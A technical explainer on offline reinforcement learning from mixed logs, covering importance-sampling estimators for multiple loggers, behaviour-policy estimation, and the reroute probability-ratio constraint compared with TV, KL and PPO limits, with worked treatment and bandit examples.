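*Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (Agarwal, Basu et al., 2017) studies how to estimate the value of a new policy from the logs of several older ones. The standard method, inverse propensity scoring, multiplies each logged reward by the new policy's probability of taking the logged action, divided by the probability under the policy that chose it, and averages the results. Actions that the new policy takes more often than the old one count for more. The estimate is unbiased if every logging policy sometimes takes each rewarded action that the new policy might take.

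The paper shows with a small example that more data can make this estimate worse. The example has two equally common situations and two actions. The right action earns 10 and the wrong one earns 1. The new policy takes the right action 80% of the time, so its true value is 8.2. One logging policy takes the right action 20% of the time and another takes it 90% of the time, and each supplies one record.

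A record from the first logger gives an estimate of 40 if it contains the right action (10 × 0.8/0.2) and 0.25 if it doesn't. A record from the second gives 8.9 if it contains the right action and 2 if it doesn't. These estimates are consistent with an unbiased method, but the first logger's vary far more.

| Estimate | Variance |
|---|---|
| Both records, each with its own logger's probabilities | 64.27 |
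| Both records, with the average policy's probabilities | 12.43 |
| The second logger's record alone | 4.27 |
| Both records, weighted by the inverse of their variances | 4.20 |

Discarding half the data cuts the variance by a factor of 15, because the plain average gives both records the same weight and the noise in the first obscures the information in the second.

Agarwal and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is the balanced estimator, which divides by the action's probability under the average policy instead of under the policy that logged it. It comes from multiple importance sampling, a technique for combining samples from several distributions that has been studied in computer graphics for rendering images. In the example, a right action from the first logger gives an estimate of 14.5 instead of 40, because the average policy takes that action 55% of the time. The estimator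 remains unbiased, and only the pooled log has to cover the new policy's actions. They prove that its variance never exceeds that of the plain estimator when both are valid. The balanced estimator can still be worse than discarding data, as the table shows.

The second remedy gives each logger a separate weight. With the best weights, the first logger's record counts for less than 2% of the estimate, and the variance is slightly lower than it would be without that record. In practice, the variances that determine these weights are unknown.

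Neither remedy is always better. Suppose two actions both earn exactly 1, one logger takes the first action 99% of the time, and the other takes the second action 99% of the time. The new policy takes each action half the time. With one record from each logger, the best-weighted estimate has a variance of 12.1. The balanced estimate is exactly 1 every time, because the average of the two logging policies is the same as the new policy.

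*Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies* (Kallus, Saito and Uehara, 2020) addresses this dilemma by deriving the lowest variance attainable when each logger supplies a fixed number of records, and an estimator that reaches it given consistent estimates of the Q-values. The estimator uses control variates, which are predictions it subtracts from the noisy data before adding back their known average. If every reward in the two-situation example could be predicted perfectly, no noise would remain to reweight, and the estimate would always be 8.2. Real predictions are least accurate for rarely sampled actions, so the guarantee is weakest where it is most needed. Kallus and colleagues partly address this by choosing the control variate to minimise variance even when the model of Q-values is wrong.

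All this assumes that the logging probabilities are known. Agarwal and colleagues consider that a mild requirement, since a company can keep the code of its old policies. When doctors or human players chose the logged actions, a learner must estimate the probabilities first.

### Behaviour models for mixed data

Many offline algorithms also need an estimate of β because they penalise a new policy for moving away from β. With a short list of actions, counting works well even for a mixed log. With continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the learner must assume a shape for the distribution, usually a single Gaussian.

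Suppose one driver passes an obstacle on the left with steering values near −1, and another passes on the right with values near +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single Gaussian fitted to both drivers' actions peaks at 0, which would steer the car straight into the obstacle. The Gaussian's density there is 1.6 times as high as at either driver's usual action, so a penalty for leaving this estimated policy pushes the learner toward an action that neither driver took.

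Zhang and Kashima (2023), in *Behavior Estimation from Multi-Source Data for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace the single estimate of the behavior policy with a set of K policies. They represent each trajectory and each policy as a vector and assign the trajectory to the policy whose vector matches its own best, so the log does not need to record who produced each trajectory. Training adjusts the vectors and a shared network so that the assigned policy predicts the trajectory's actions. The K policies also share one network for their Q-values, which helps make up for the shortage of data from each contributor.

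They built this model into BRAC-v, an algorithm that penalises divergence between the new policy and the estimated behaviour policy. In their version, LBRAC-v, the penalty on each record uses the policy assigned to its trajectory. To isolate the effect of mixing, they trained five agents for the same number of steps on each of three simulated robots. They then built logs of one million transitions from the first agent alone, the first two, and so on up to all five. With five agents, BRAC-v lost about half the performance it had with one. LBRAC-v stayed roughly constant, as did two older methods that learn a flexible generative model of the logged actions.

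Zhang and Kashima also used standard benchmark logs, scored on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. On logs collected while an agent was still training, BRAC-v scored 0.9 for a walking robot and 0.6 for a hopping one, while LBRAC-v scored 76 and 82. These comparisons are harder to interpret than the first experiment. Zhang and Kashima tried five values of K and reported the best for each log, which favours their method through the same selection effect that inflates the highest Q-value. They took the BRAC-v scores from an earlier publication. LBRAC-v also raised the score from 31 to 100 on a hopping log from a single agent, so something other than modelling several contributors must explain part of its gains.

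A mixture of Gaussians is a simpler alternative. It can have a peak at each driver's usual action and almost no probability in between. Zhang and Kashima's method, LBRAC-v, scored higher than F-BRC, which uses a mixture model of behaviour, on nine of the twelve benchmark logs. A mixture describes each state separately, so it does not capture that the driver who steers left here also brakes early at the next corner. Assigning whole trajectories preserves that link.

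But assigning trajectories can create conflicting constraints. If the log contains both drivers in the same state, training pulls the new policy toward −1 on one trajectory and toward +1 on the other. Zhang and Kashima measure the penalty by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π(a|s) − log b(a|s) over the new policy's actions, where b is the assigned policy. For a new policy that copies one driver, the penalty is 0 on that driver's records and 200 on the other's, an average of 100. For a policy centred on the obstacle, it is 50 on both. The penalty is therefore lower for steering at the obstacle, and only the estimated Q-values can prevent the collision. With a two-peaked mixture as the reference, the penalty is 0.7 for copying either driver and more than 40 for aiming at the obstacle. LBRAC-v's good results do not rule out this problem, because the agents in those logs may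 rarely have acted differently in the same states.

### Weighting trajectories

Even an accurate model of β can be a poor reference if most contributors were bad at the task. If the log holds 10 episodes from the expert, who earns 10, and 90 from the novice, who earns 2, the average policy earns 2.8. Any rule that keeps the new policy close to that average will also keep it near the novice.

Trajectory weighting changes the reference by counting good episodes more heavily before computing β. If each episode's weight is proportional to its return, the expert's episodes have a total weight of 100 and the novice's 180. The new average policy earns (100 × 10 + 180 × 2)/280, or about 4.9. In general, weighting by return raises the average return by the variance of the returns divided by their mean, so it helps most when a few contributors are much better than the rest and has no effect when all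 episodes have the same return.

Weighting by return also reduces the mixing error but does not remove it. In the earlier example with equal numbers of episodes, it cuts the false advantage of action a from 3.7 to 1.4, because the expert's episodes now carry most of the weight in the average for both actions.

After weighting, the 100 episodes above give about the same precision as 58 equally weighted ones, and stronger weights reduce that number further. The weights also favor lucky outcomes. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 20, another gives 100 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, and the log contains both equally often. Weighting by return lowers the risky action's share to a third and raises the policy's expected reward from 15 to 16.7. But the top 5% of episodes are all wins from the risky action, so a policy that copies only those always takes the risky action and averages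 10.

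## Capping how much each action's probability may change

However a learner estimates β, it must still decide how far to move away from it. If the new policy takes an action c times as often as the behaviour policy did, the factor (β − π)²/β in the variance of the improvement penalty equals β(1 − c)², so limiting c limits the factor. Sarafian and colleagues call this restriction the **reroute constraint**. A policy π is a reroute(c_min, c_max) of β if, for every state and action,

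c_min ≤ π(a|s)/β(a|s) ≤ c_max

The first limit is at most 1 and the second is at least 1, so β itself always qualifies. Under reroute(0.5, 1.5), an action that doctors chose 60% of the time must have a probability between 30% and 90%, and one they chose 1% of the time must have a probability between 0.5% and 1.5%.

The upper limit keeps the new policy to actions that the log covers. The lower limit stops a learner from discarding a popular action just because a small log contains no evidence in its favour.

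### The Max-Reroute algorithm

The goal is to find the policy within these limits that has the largest estimated improvement, Σₐ π(a|s) Â(s,a), where Â is the estimated advantage. This is a linear program because the objective and the limits are linear in π. Max-Reroute solves it by giving every action its minimum probability, then distributing the remaining probability from highest to lowest estimated advantage, filling each action to its cap before moving to the next.

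Take the sepsis state again, with reroute(0.5, 1.5) and the exact Q-values:

1. Every treatment gets half its old probability: 0.05 for no treatment, 0.30 for fluids, 0.025 for vasopressors and 0.125 for both. That uses 0.50 and leaves 0.50.
2. Giving both treatments has the highest advantage. Its cap is 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, so it takes another 0.25.
3. Fluids come next. They could take another 0.60, but only 0.25 remains, which brings them to 0.55.
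4. Nothing is left for vasopressors alone or no treatment, so both stay at half their old probability.

With doctors making all later decisions, the expected return for this one rises from 0.48 to 0.515. Survival rises from 74% to just under 76%, compared with 80% for the greedy step. No other policy within the limits does better, because the only changes still allowed would move probability from a better treatment to a worse one.

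In effect, Max-Reroute ranks β's probability from the best action to the worst, then multiplies the top half by 1.5 and the bottom half by 0.5. With other limits, the share it multiplies by c_max is (1 − c_min)/(c_max − c_min).

The calculation needs only the estimates for one state, so a program can do it when it reaches that state, without training another network. Maximising the improvement separately in each state doesn't always maximise the total improvement, although Sarafian and colleagues argue that it does. The total weights each state by how often the new policy visits it, and an action with a slightly lower advantage may lead to states where the new policy can gain much more. In their 2018 version, they claim only that this is the best guess available without a model of the environment.

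### Why only the ranking matters

Max-Reroute uses the estimates only to rank the actions. Suppose, as before, that all five patients who received vasopressors alone survive, so the estimate for that treatment is 1.00 instead of 0.40. If the other estimates are exact, vasopressors now rank first, and the algorithm raises their probability to its cap of 0.075. Both treatments together still get 0.375, fluids get 0.50 and no treatment gets 0.05. Max-Reroute would return the same policy if the estimate for vasopressors were 0.61 or 10, since vasopressors would still rank first. The policy's true value is 0.51, which is 0.005 lower than it would be without the error. A greedy step on the same estimates would give a true value of 0.40.

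If the ranking is right, Max-Reroute meets the ranking condition described earlier, so the new policy is at least as good as β. Sarafian and colleagues suggest that using only the ranking also makes the method more resilient to estimation errors. But a greedy step uses only the ranking too, so the protection in this example comes from the cap. A drawback of ignoring the size of the advantages is that a lead of 0.001 moves as much probability as a lead of 0.5.

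The cap helps more in the eleven-action example, where the behaviour policy has a value of 0.86 and a greedy step averages 0.64. If k of the ten rare actions outrank the common one, reroute(0.5, 1.5) gives each of those k actions a probability of 1.5%, each other rare action 0.5%, and the common action the rest. The new policy's true value is 0.88 − 0.004k. On average k is about 1, so the new policy averages 0.876. It is worse than the behaviour policy only if at least six rare actions outrank the common one, which almost never happens.

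Here the upper limit provides all the protection. With c_min = 0, the average would be 0.894, because the policy could drop the rare actions that rank below the common one, and those actions are truly worse. The lower limit is useful when the logged rewards make a good action look worse than it is.

### Limits on total variation

Many earlier methods restrict the total amount of probability that a policy may shift. The **total variation** between two policies in a state is

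TV(π, β) = ½ Σₐ |π(a|s) − β(a|s)|

A limit of 0.25 lets a policy move a quarter of its probability from some actions to others. Every reroute(0.5, 1.5) policy satisfies this limit, but so do many policies that are not reroutes, because the whole quarter may go to a single rare action.

The best policy under the limit, which Sarafian and colleagues call Max-TV, does this by adding up to 0.25 to the probability of the highest-ranked action and taking it from the lowest-ranked ones. In the eleven-action example, one of the rare actions ranks first in about two logs out of three, and Max-TV then raises its probability from 1% to 26%. The average value is 0.83, which is better than a greedy step but worse than keeping the behaviour policy unchanged. When the ranking is right, Max-TV gains more than Max-Reroute. With exact Q-values in the sepsis state, it reaches 0.55, compared with 0.515 for Max-Reroute.

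### Limits on KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the previous section depends on the order of the two policies:

KL(β‖π) = Σₐ β(a|s) log[β(a|s)/π(a|s)]

KL(π‖β) = Σₐ π(a|s) log[π(a|s)/β(a|s)]

These divergences have conflicting names in the literature. Usually, the "forward" divergence puts the fixed distribution first and the "reverse" divergence puts the one being optimised first, as in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026). Here β is fixed, so KL(β‖π) is forward and KL(π‖β) is reverse. Sarafian and colleagues swap the labels, calling KL(π‖β) "forward KL" and KL(β‖π) "backward KL". They follow *Supervised Policy Update for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vuong, Zhang and Ross, 2018). Its main text prints both constraints as KL(π‖β), but the proof in its appendix uses the correct order for each.

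*CPGD* (2025), a paper on training language models, notes that the two directions lead to nearly the same updates when the probability ratios are close to 1. In that range, both are about half the chi-squared divergence. They differ more when a rare action's probability rises a lot. The table shows what happens when a policy raises one action's probability to 10% and lowers all the others proportionally.

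| Old probability | Ratio | TV | KL(β‖π) | KL(π‖β) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| One in a million | 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 0 | Infinite | 0.10 | 0.11 | Infinite | Infinite |

KL(β‖π) barely distinguishes a rare action from one that the log doesn't contain. Sarafian and colleagues illustrate this with a behaviour policy that always takes one action, while the estimates favour another that it never takes. A limit of δ on KL(β‖π) lets the new policy take the absent action with probability up to 1 − e^(−δ), or 9.5% for δ = 0.1. Their appendix misprints this as e^(−δ). The limit does prevent π from abandoning any action that β sometimes takes, because the divergence would then be infinite.

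A limit on KL(π‖β) rules out actions that β never takes, but KL(π‖β) grows only with the logarithm of the ratio π/β. Between the first two rows of the table, it rises about sevenfold, while the chi-squared divergence rises about 12,000-fold. A limit of 1.06 on KL(π‖β) would still allow the new policy to take an action 100,000 times as often as before.

Vuong and colleagues derive the best policy under each limit. For KL(π‖β) it is

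π(a|s) = β(a|s) exp(A(s,a)/λ) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one, and a smaller λ allows a larger change. Suppose an action has a probability of 1%, its A/λ is 5, and A/λ is 0 for all the others. (Only the differences matter, because Z cancels any constant added to all the advantages.) The exponential multiplies the first action's weight by 148, from 0.01 to 1.48, while the others keep a total weight of 0.99. The new probability is 1.48/2.47, or about 60%. A cap of 1.5 would allow 1.5%.

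With λ fixed, the change also depends on the units of reward. In the log where vasopressors look better than they are, λ = 1 raises their probability from 5% to 8%, and the true value rises to 0.49. If every reward were multiplied by ten and λ stayed the same, the probability would rise to 85%, and the true value in the original units would fall to 0.42. Max-Reroute would return the same policy in both cases. Fixing the divergence δ instead of λ removes the dependence on units, but the learner must then estimate a λ for each state from the same noisy advantages.

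For KL(β‖π), the solution is

π(a|s) = β(a|s) λ(s) / (λ′(s) − A(s,a))

where λ and λ′ make the probabilities add up to one and use the whole divergence limit. The ratio λ/(λ′ − A) grows without bound as an action's advantage approaches λ′. The formula appears to give an absent action zero probability, but the derivation only holds if β gives some probability to the best-rated action. Otherwise the best policy moves probability to the absent action, as in the two-action illustration.

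### The PPO objective

Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, is an algorithm for online learning that also works with probability ratios, and its limits look much like the reroute constraint. With r = π(a|s)/β(a|s), it maximises

Σₐ β(a|s) min( r A(s,a), clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A(s,a) )

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the interval with the nearer end of it. For an action with a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once the ratio passes 1 + ε. For an action with a negative advantage, it stops rising once the ratio falls below 1 − ε. Nothing pulls the ratio back in either case, so PPO removes the incentive to leave the interval but does not forbid leaving it.

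Sarafian and colleagues show that this leaves the best policy undetermined. In the log where the estimate for vasopressors is 1.00, the estimated state value is 0.51. Fluids, at 0.50, now have a slightly negative advantage, so only vasopressors and the combined treatment look better than average. With ε = 0.5, raising these two to 1.5 times their old probabilities uses 0.45 of the total probability. The objective doesn't determine where the other 0.55 goes.

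Max-PPO, their algorithm for maximising the PPO objective, gives all the spare probability to the top-ranked action. This raises vasopressors from 5% to 62.5%, and the policy's true value is 0.475, slightly below the doctors' 0.48. Another policy gives vasopressors 7.5%, fluids 30%, no treatment 5% and both treatments 57.5%. It scores the same on the PPO objective, but its true value is 0.53.

In practice, a neural network reaches one of these policies by gradient steps from its starting point. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the clipping as a mask on individual records. A record stops contributing a gradient once its ratio has risen by more than ε if its advantage is positive, or fallen by more than ε if its advantage is negative. Updates from other records can still push the ratio further, because the same network produces all the probabilities.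 *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) therefore describes PPO as neither strictly bounding the ratio nor enforcing a defined divergence limit.

Applying each rule to the log with the overrated vasopressors gives these policies:

| Rule | No treatment | Fluids | Vasopressors | Both | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 10% | 60% | 5% | 25% | 0.480 |
| Greedy step | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.400 |
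| Max-PPO, ε = 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0.475 |
| KL(β‖π) ≤ 0.1 | 5% | 51% | 19% | 25% | 0.485 |
| TV ≤ 0.25 | 0% | 45% | 30% | 25% | 0.495 |
| KL(π‖β) ≤ 0.1 | 3% | 53% | 15% | 28% | 0.500 |
| Reroute(0.5, 1.5) | 5% | 50% | 7.5% | 37.5% | 0.510 |

The limits allow different amounts of change, so the last column doesn't rank the methods. Much of the gain also comes from leaving fewer patients untreated, and the estimates correctly rank no treatment last. The vasopressor column is more informative because it shows that only reroute keeps the new probability close to the old one, however large the error is.

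Vuong and colleagues also solve a version that actually caps the ratio, so it is closer to reroute than PPO is. They require |π − β|/β ≤ ε for every sampled action and limit the sum of the squares of these relative changes over the sample. The average of those squares estimates the chi-squared divergence. The solution changes each probability in proportion to the action's advantage until it reaches the cap, so a tiny advantage produces only a tiny change.

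They tested this version on ten simulated robots, where it outperformed Trust Region Policy Optimization, an earlier online algorithm that limits KL divergence, by 6% on average. Their version with a KL(π‖β) limit did so by 27%. But each round of training collected fresh data, which could correct a mistaken increase in an action's probability, so these results are weak evidence of how either version would perform on a fixed log.

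### When a greedy step does better

With two actions, simple formulas show when a cap helps. Let b be the behaviour policy's probability of taking the better action, let Δ be the gap between the two true means, and let P be the ranking probability, the chance that the log's averages put the better action first. Measured from the worse action's mean, the behaviour policy is worth bΔ. A greedy step takes the better action with probability P over all possible logs, so it is worth PΔ on average. The change is

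greedy: Δ(P − b)

Under reroute(0.5, 1.5), the better action can gain at most half its own probability, and the other action can lose at most half of its own. A correct ranking therefore raises the better action's probability by 0.5 min(b, 1 − b). A wrong ranking lowers it by the same amount, because the same two limits apply with the actions exchanged. Weighting these outcomes by P and 1 − P gives

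reroute: 0.5 Δ min(b, 1 − b) (2P − 1)

This is positive whenever the ranking is right more than half the time. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ₁ for the worse action and σ₂ for the better one, and the log has N records,

P = Φ( Δ / √( σ₁²/(N(1 − b)) + σ₂²/(N b) ) )

which treats the number of records of each action as equal to its expected value. P is then always above one half, so this setting of reroute gains on average for every b strictly between 0 and 1.

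Sarafian and colleagues plot the effect of a single improvement step for means of −1 and 1, with several log sizes and variances. For these means, a log of 50 records and standard deviations of 5, the formulas give:

| b | P | Greedy step | Reroute(0.5, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | +1.40 | +0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | +1.20 | +0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | +0.84 | +0.42 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | +0.40 | +0.24 |
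| 0.8 | 0.87 | +0.14 | +0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | −0.20 | +0.06 |

The averages don't show how much riskier a greedy step is than reroute. The ranking is wrong in one log out of five. At b = 0.9, a greedy step gains 0.20 if the ranking is correct but loses 1.80 if it is wrong, while reroute gains or loses only 0.10.

Sarafian and colleagues read their plot in the same way. They report that a greedy step is better when the behaviour policy takes the better action no more than half the time, and that for good behaviour policies it can be better to change nothing. The formulas confirm the first claim for any log size, since at b ≤ 0.5 the greedy step beats reroute(0.5, 1.5) whenever P exceeds one half. Above one half, the answer depends on the data. In this example the greedy step remains better until b is nearly 0.8, and it starts to lose value at about 0.85. (The plotted quantity is the regret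 of β minus the regret of π, so a positive number means that the new policy is better, although the published caption states the opposite.)

Their explanation is less convincing. They say the greedy step succeeds with poor behaviour policies because the log contains many samples of the worse action, so its value is estimated accurately. But with equal variances, P is 0.80 at both b = 0.1 and b = 0.9, because P depends on the error in the difference between the two averages, which is the same in both cases. The greedy step therefore ends up with the same average value in both cases, which is better than the poor behaviour policy (b = 0.1) but worse than the good one (b = 0.9).

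Sarafian and colleagues also warn that a large c_max is unsafe. At b = 0.9, reroute(0, 2) averages a gain of 0.12, twice that of reroute(0.5, 1.5). If c_max is raised to 5 and c_min stays at 0, a wrong ranking can raise the worse action's probability from 10% to 50%, while a correct one can lower it only from 10% to zero. The ranking must be right at least 80% of the time to avoid an average loss, and the average gain in this example falls to almost zero.

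If unrecorded differences between patients or the mixing error make the ranking wrong more often than right, Reroute lowers the value on average, though by much less than a greedy step does.

### What the cap costs

The reroute constraint does not loosen as the log grows. At b = 0.9 in the two-action example, the greedy step performs as well as the behaviour policy at about 114 records and overtakes reroute(0.5, 1.5) at about 176. With unlimited data, the greedy step would gain 0.20, while reroute would never gain more than 0.10. The lower limit of 0.5 is also fixed, so if doctors gave a harmful treatment to 60% of patients, the new policy must still give it to at least 30%, even with proof of the harm from 10,000 records.

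Sarafian and colleagues saw this drawback in Taxi, the simulated grid described earlier. They learned from the records of two drivers and varied how many episodes each supplied. Max-Reroute scored higher than Max-TV with small and medium logs, but lower with large ones. They also gave missing state-action pairs random Q-values, to crudely imitate a neural network's estimates. Reroute was insensitive to these values, while Max-TV made the policy worse than the drivers' average behaviour. The greedy step did badly throughout because it easily led the taxi into loops.

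They advise choosing the limits by hand. A low c_min suits a log whose contributors made many mistakes, a high c_min suits a task where an error can be very harmful, and c_max should reflect the size of the log and how much its contributors explored. The limits can therefore be loosened somewhat, but the same two numbers apply to every state, whether it appears in the log five times or five thousand. Other methods set the restriction separately for each state and action, based on how often the pair appears in the log.

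When β is estimated by counting, an action absent from the log has an estimated probability of zero, and any multiple of zero is zero, so the new policy can never include it. This is a sensible precaution because the log contains no evidence about the action, but it also prevents the method from discovering a treatment that nobody tried. A neural network that estimates β usually gives every action some small probability, so the exclusion becomes approximate. For example, an absent action with an estimated probability of 0.1% may rise to 0.15%.

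Rare actions that appear in the log gain probability slowly. With c_max = 1.5, raising an action from 1% to 50% takes ten steps, since 1.5⁹ is about 38 and 1.5¹⁰ about 58. An online learner gathers new data at each step, but with a fixed log, only the first step has the protection described here. After ten steps, the action would be 50 times as likely as under the original β, but the log would contain no more examples of it. Sarafian and colleagues report that their scores fell when they evaluated the improved policy from the same log and applied the method again.

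In online training, near-zero actions recover faster because the agent follows the greedy policy 10% of the time and a reroute(0.1, 2) policy the other 90%. If an action with a 1% probability ranks first, its probability can then rise to 0.9 × 2% + 10%, or 11.8%. This far exceeds the 2% cap, which is reasonable only because the next batch of data will show whether the action is as good as estimated.

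Several recent papers on training language models, which choose one word fragment (token) at a time, object to ratio limits for this reason. *BandPO* (2026) points out that fixed ratio limits shrink the permitted increase toward zero as an action's old probability approaches zero, even if the action is good. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a token whose probability rises from 0.01% to 1%. The ratio is 100, so PPO clips the update heavily, although the probability rose by less than one percentage point. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) instead limits the absolute change in each sampled token's probability, |π − β|.

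With a fixed log, that alternative would have the same weakness as total variation, because it would allow the same increase for an action with five records as for one with five thousand. The disagreement arises because language-model training usually keeps generating and scoring new answers. Those scores soon reveal a mistaken increase, so the slow growth of good rare actions is the bigger problem.

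The cap also applies to one decision at a time, so small changes can multiply over an episode. If every decision in a sequence of 18 becomes 1.5 times as likely, the whole sequence becomes about 1,480 times as likely. A series of treatments that was very rare in the log could become fairly common, and it may lead to states with very few records in the log. These changes affect the improvement penalty through the visit count ρ^π, which the reroute constraint does not directly limit.

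## When the best action has a highly variable reward

The two-action example above gave both actions equally variable rewards. When the variances differ, the ranking probability P depends on which action is noisy and how often it appears in the log. Rearranging the formula for P gives the number of records needed to reach a chosen value of it:

N = z² (σ₁²/β₁ + σ₂²/β₂) / Δ²

Here β₁ and β₂ are the shares of the log from the worse and the better action, Δ is the gap between their means, and z is the normal quantile for the chosen P (1.64 for 95%). Each action adds its variance divided by its share, so a noisy reward matters much more when the action is rare than when it is common.

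Suppose the mean rewards are again −1 and 1, and the log has 100 records, only ten of them for the better action. If the better action's rewards have a standard deviation of 12 and the worse action's have a standard deviation of 1, the two terms in the sum are 1,440 and 1.1, and P is 0.70. If the standard deviations are swapped, the terms are 10 and 160, and P is 0.94. P would reach 0.95 with about 975 records in the first case and 115 in the second.

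If the better action has 90 of the 100 records instead, the results reverse. P is 0.94 when the better action has the noisy reward and 0.70 when the worse action does. With 50 records each, P is 0.88 in both cases. A variable reward therefore makes the best action hard to recognise only when the log also has few records of that action.

These figures assume normally distributed averages, for which P never falls below one half. Rare large rewards can push it lower. Suppose one action pays 30 one time in twenty and otherwise nothing, for a mean of 1.5, and the alternative always pays 1. With ten records of the risky action, 60% of logs contain no win, so the better action ranks first in only 40% of logs, compared with 60% under the normal formula. Rare large losses can make the worse action rank first. An action that usually pays 1.2 but loses 100 one time in a hundred has a mean of only 0.19,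 yet 90% of logs with ten records of it contain no loss, so it ranks above an alternative that always pays 1 in those logs.

### An experiment with repeated learning

Sarafian and colleagues tested how unequal variances affect a learner that keeps collecting data. Their problem has two actions with normally distributed rewards. The learner begins with ten random samples, then repeatedly chooses actions, updates its estimates and recomputes its policy. It follows that policy 90% of the time and picks an action at random the other 10%. No action's probability under the policy may fall below 0.1%. After a reward r, the estimate for the chosen action changes by the rule

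Q(a) ← (1 − α) Q(a) + α r

The comparison covered five ways of recomputing the policy: reroute(0.5, 1.5), Max-TV with a limit of 0.25, Max-PPO with ε = 0.5, a greedy step, and the exponential rule for KL(π‖β) with λ = 1. This problem has two actions, so only one can have a positive advantage. Max-PPO gives that action all the probability, which makes it identical to the greedy step here.

Sarafian and colleagues ran all five with both orders of the variances and with two learning rates. One learning rate was α = 1/n, where n is the number of samples, which makes the estimate a plain average. The other was a constant 0.01, which gives recent rewards more weight. In a shorter version of the paper, which shows 2,000 iterations, they label the standard deviations as 1 and 12.

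When the worse action was the noisy one, every rule converged quickly on the better action, though reroute was slightly slower than the rest. When the better action was the noisy one, reroute had the best early results, followed by the KL rule. Their lead shrank over time with α = 1/n, because an average over a long history becomes accurate under any rule, but it persisted with the constant rate. Sarafian and colleagues consider the constant rate more representative of problems with many steps, where the policy changes during training and a plain average would still give full weight to early returns that no longer describe the current policy. They therefore expect reroute to keep an advantage over greedy steps throughout training.

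### Early commitment

Each action gets about five of the ten random samples. Ranking the actions by their plain averages then gives the wrong order in about 36% of runs, whether the better or the worse action is the noisy one. The learner can correct this mistake faster in one case than in the other.

Suppose the actions' mean rewards are −1 and 1, as in the one-step analysis, and the noisy action's first five rewards average five points away from its true mean, a little less than one standard error. If the noisy action is the worse one, its average might be 4. A greedy learner then takes it 95% of the time, and after about eight steps, eight more rewards near its true mean bring its average below 1, the better action's mean.

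If the better action is the noisy one, its average reward so far might be −4. It needs eight more typical rewards to raise that average above −1, but the learner now chooses it only when exploring. Exploration picks each action half the time, so the better action gets 5% of the samples, and eight of them take about 160 steps. Meanwhile, the learner keeps refining its already accurate estimate of the worse action.

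A constant learning rate prolongs the delay. With α = 0.01, halving the error in an action's estimated value takes 69 samples of that action. This takes about 73 steps if the action is sampled 95% of the time, but nearly 1,400 steps, most of the experiment, if it is sampled 5% of the time.

The greedy rule in this experiment is a standard algorithm called ε-greedy. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) shows that it acts risk-averse. When two actions have equal mean rewards, its probability of choosing the less variable one approaches 1 under a wide range of conditions. It can also favor the less variable action for a while when the more variable action has the higher mean, as the more variable action does in the harder half of the experiment.

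The five rules differ in how fast they stop sampling the better action. The table below starts from an even split and assumes that the better action keeps ranking second and that each rule measures its changes against the behaviour policy, including exploration.

| Rule | Better action's share after one update | After two | After many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy step, Max-PPO | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| TV ≤ 0.25 | 28% | 7% | 5% |
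| KL rule, estimated gap of 1 | 29% | 17% | 8% |
| Reroute(0.5, 1.5) | 28% | 17% | 9% |

Under reroute, collecting the eight samples that correct the mistake would take about 88 steps instead of 160. The KL rule does nearly as well in the table, but only because the estimated gap is small. With an estimated gap of 5, which is common when averaging five rewards this noisy, the KL rule would cut the better action's share to about 6% in one update.

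When the ranking is right, the same restraint lowers the average reward by 0.08 if the means are two points apart, because Reroute would keep giving the worse action 9% of the samples, while a greedy learner would give it 5%. Applying the cap to the policy before exploration would nearly eliminate this permanent loss, but it would also remove most of the protection, because a persistent wrong ranking would reduce the better action's share to about 5% within nine updates. Sarafian and colleagues report the slightly slower convergence but not the permanent loss.

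Slowing the learner down is an old remedy. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) found that when organisations learn from experience, slower or less precise adaptation makes them more willing to pursue risky and new activities, but also makes them persist longer with poor ones.

### One improvement from a fixed log

In the experiment, reroute helps by keeping the learner sampling an action that has disappointed it. An offline learner gets no further samples, so this benefit does not carry over. The formulas in the previous section give the average change in value from a single improvement step, here for a log of 100 records and means of −1 and 1:

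| Better action's share of the log | Action with standard deviation 12 | P | Greedy step | Reroute(0.5, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Better | 0.70 | +1.20 | +0.04 |
| 10% | Worse | 0.94 | +1.67 | +0.09 |
| 90% | Better | 0.94 | +0.07 | +0.09 |
| 90% | Worse | 0.70 | −0.40 | +0.04 |

The top row is the fixed-log version of the hard case, where the best action is rare and its reward is highly variable. A greedy step picks the wrong action in 30% of logs but still gains thirty times as much as reroute on average. This is because the behaviour policy already takes the worse action nine times out of ten, so a wrong pick lowers the expected reward only slightly. The cap prevents a loss only in the bottom row, where the best action is common and has a steady reward, while the reward of the rare alternative is noisy.

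The experiment is therefore evidence that a cap can help a learner that is still gathering data. It doesn't show that a variable best action is a reason to use a cap on a fixed log. The reason to use one there is that a rare, noisy action could rank first even though it is worse than the others.

### Logs written by adaptive learners

The two settings overlap when a learner collected the logged data. For example, recommendation software often adjusts its choices as it collects data, and doctors may stop using a treatment after a few bad results. An early commitment then affects the data in the log, even though the offline learner didn't make it.

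An online learner corrects its overestimates by acting on them but rarely tests its underestimates. Denrell and March call the resulting bias against risky and unfamiliar options the **hot stove effect**.

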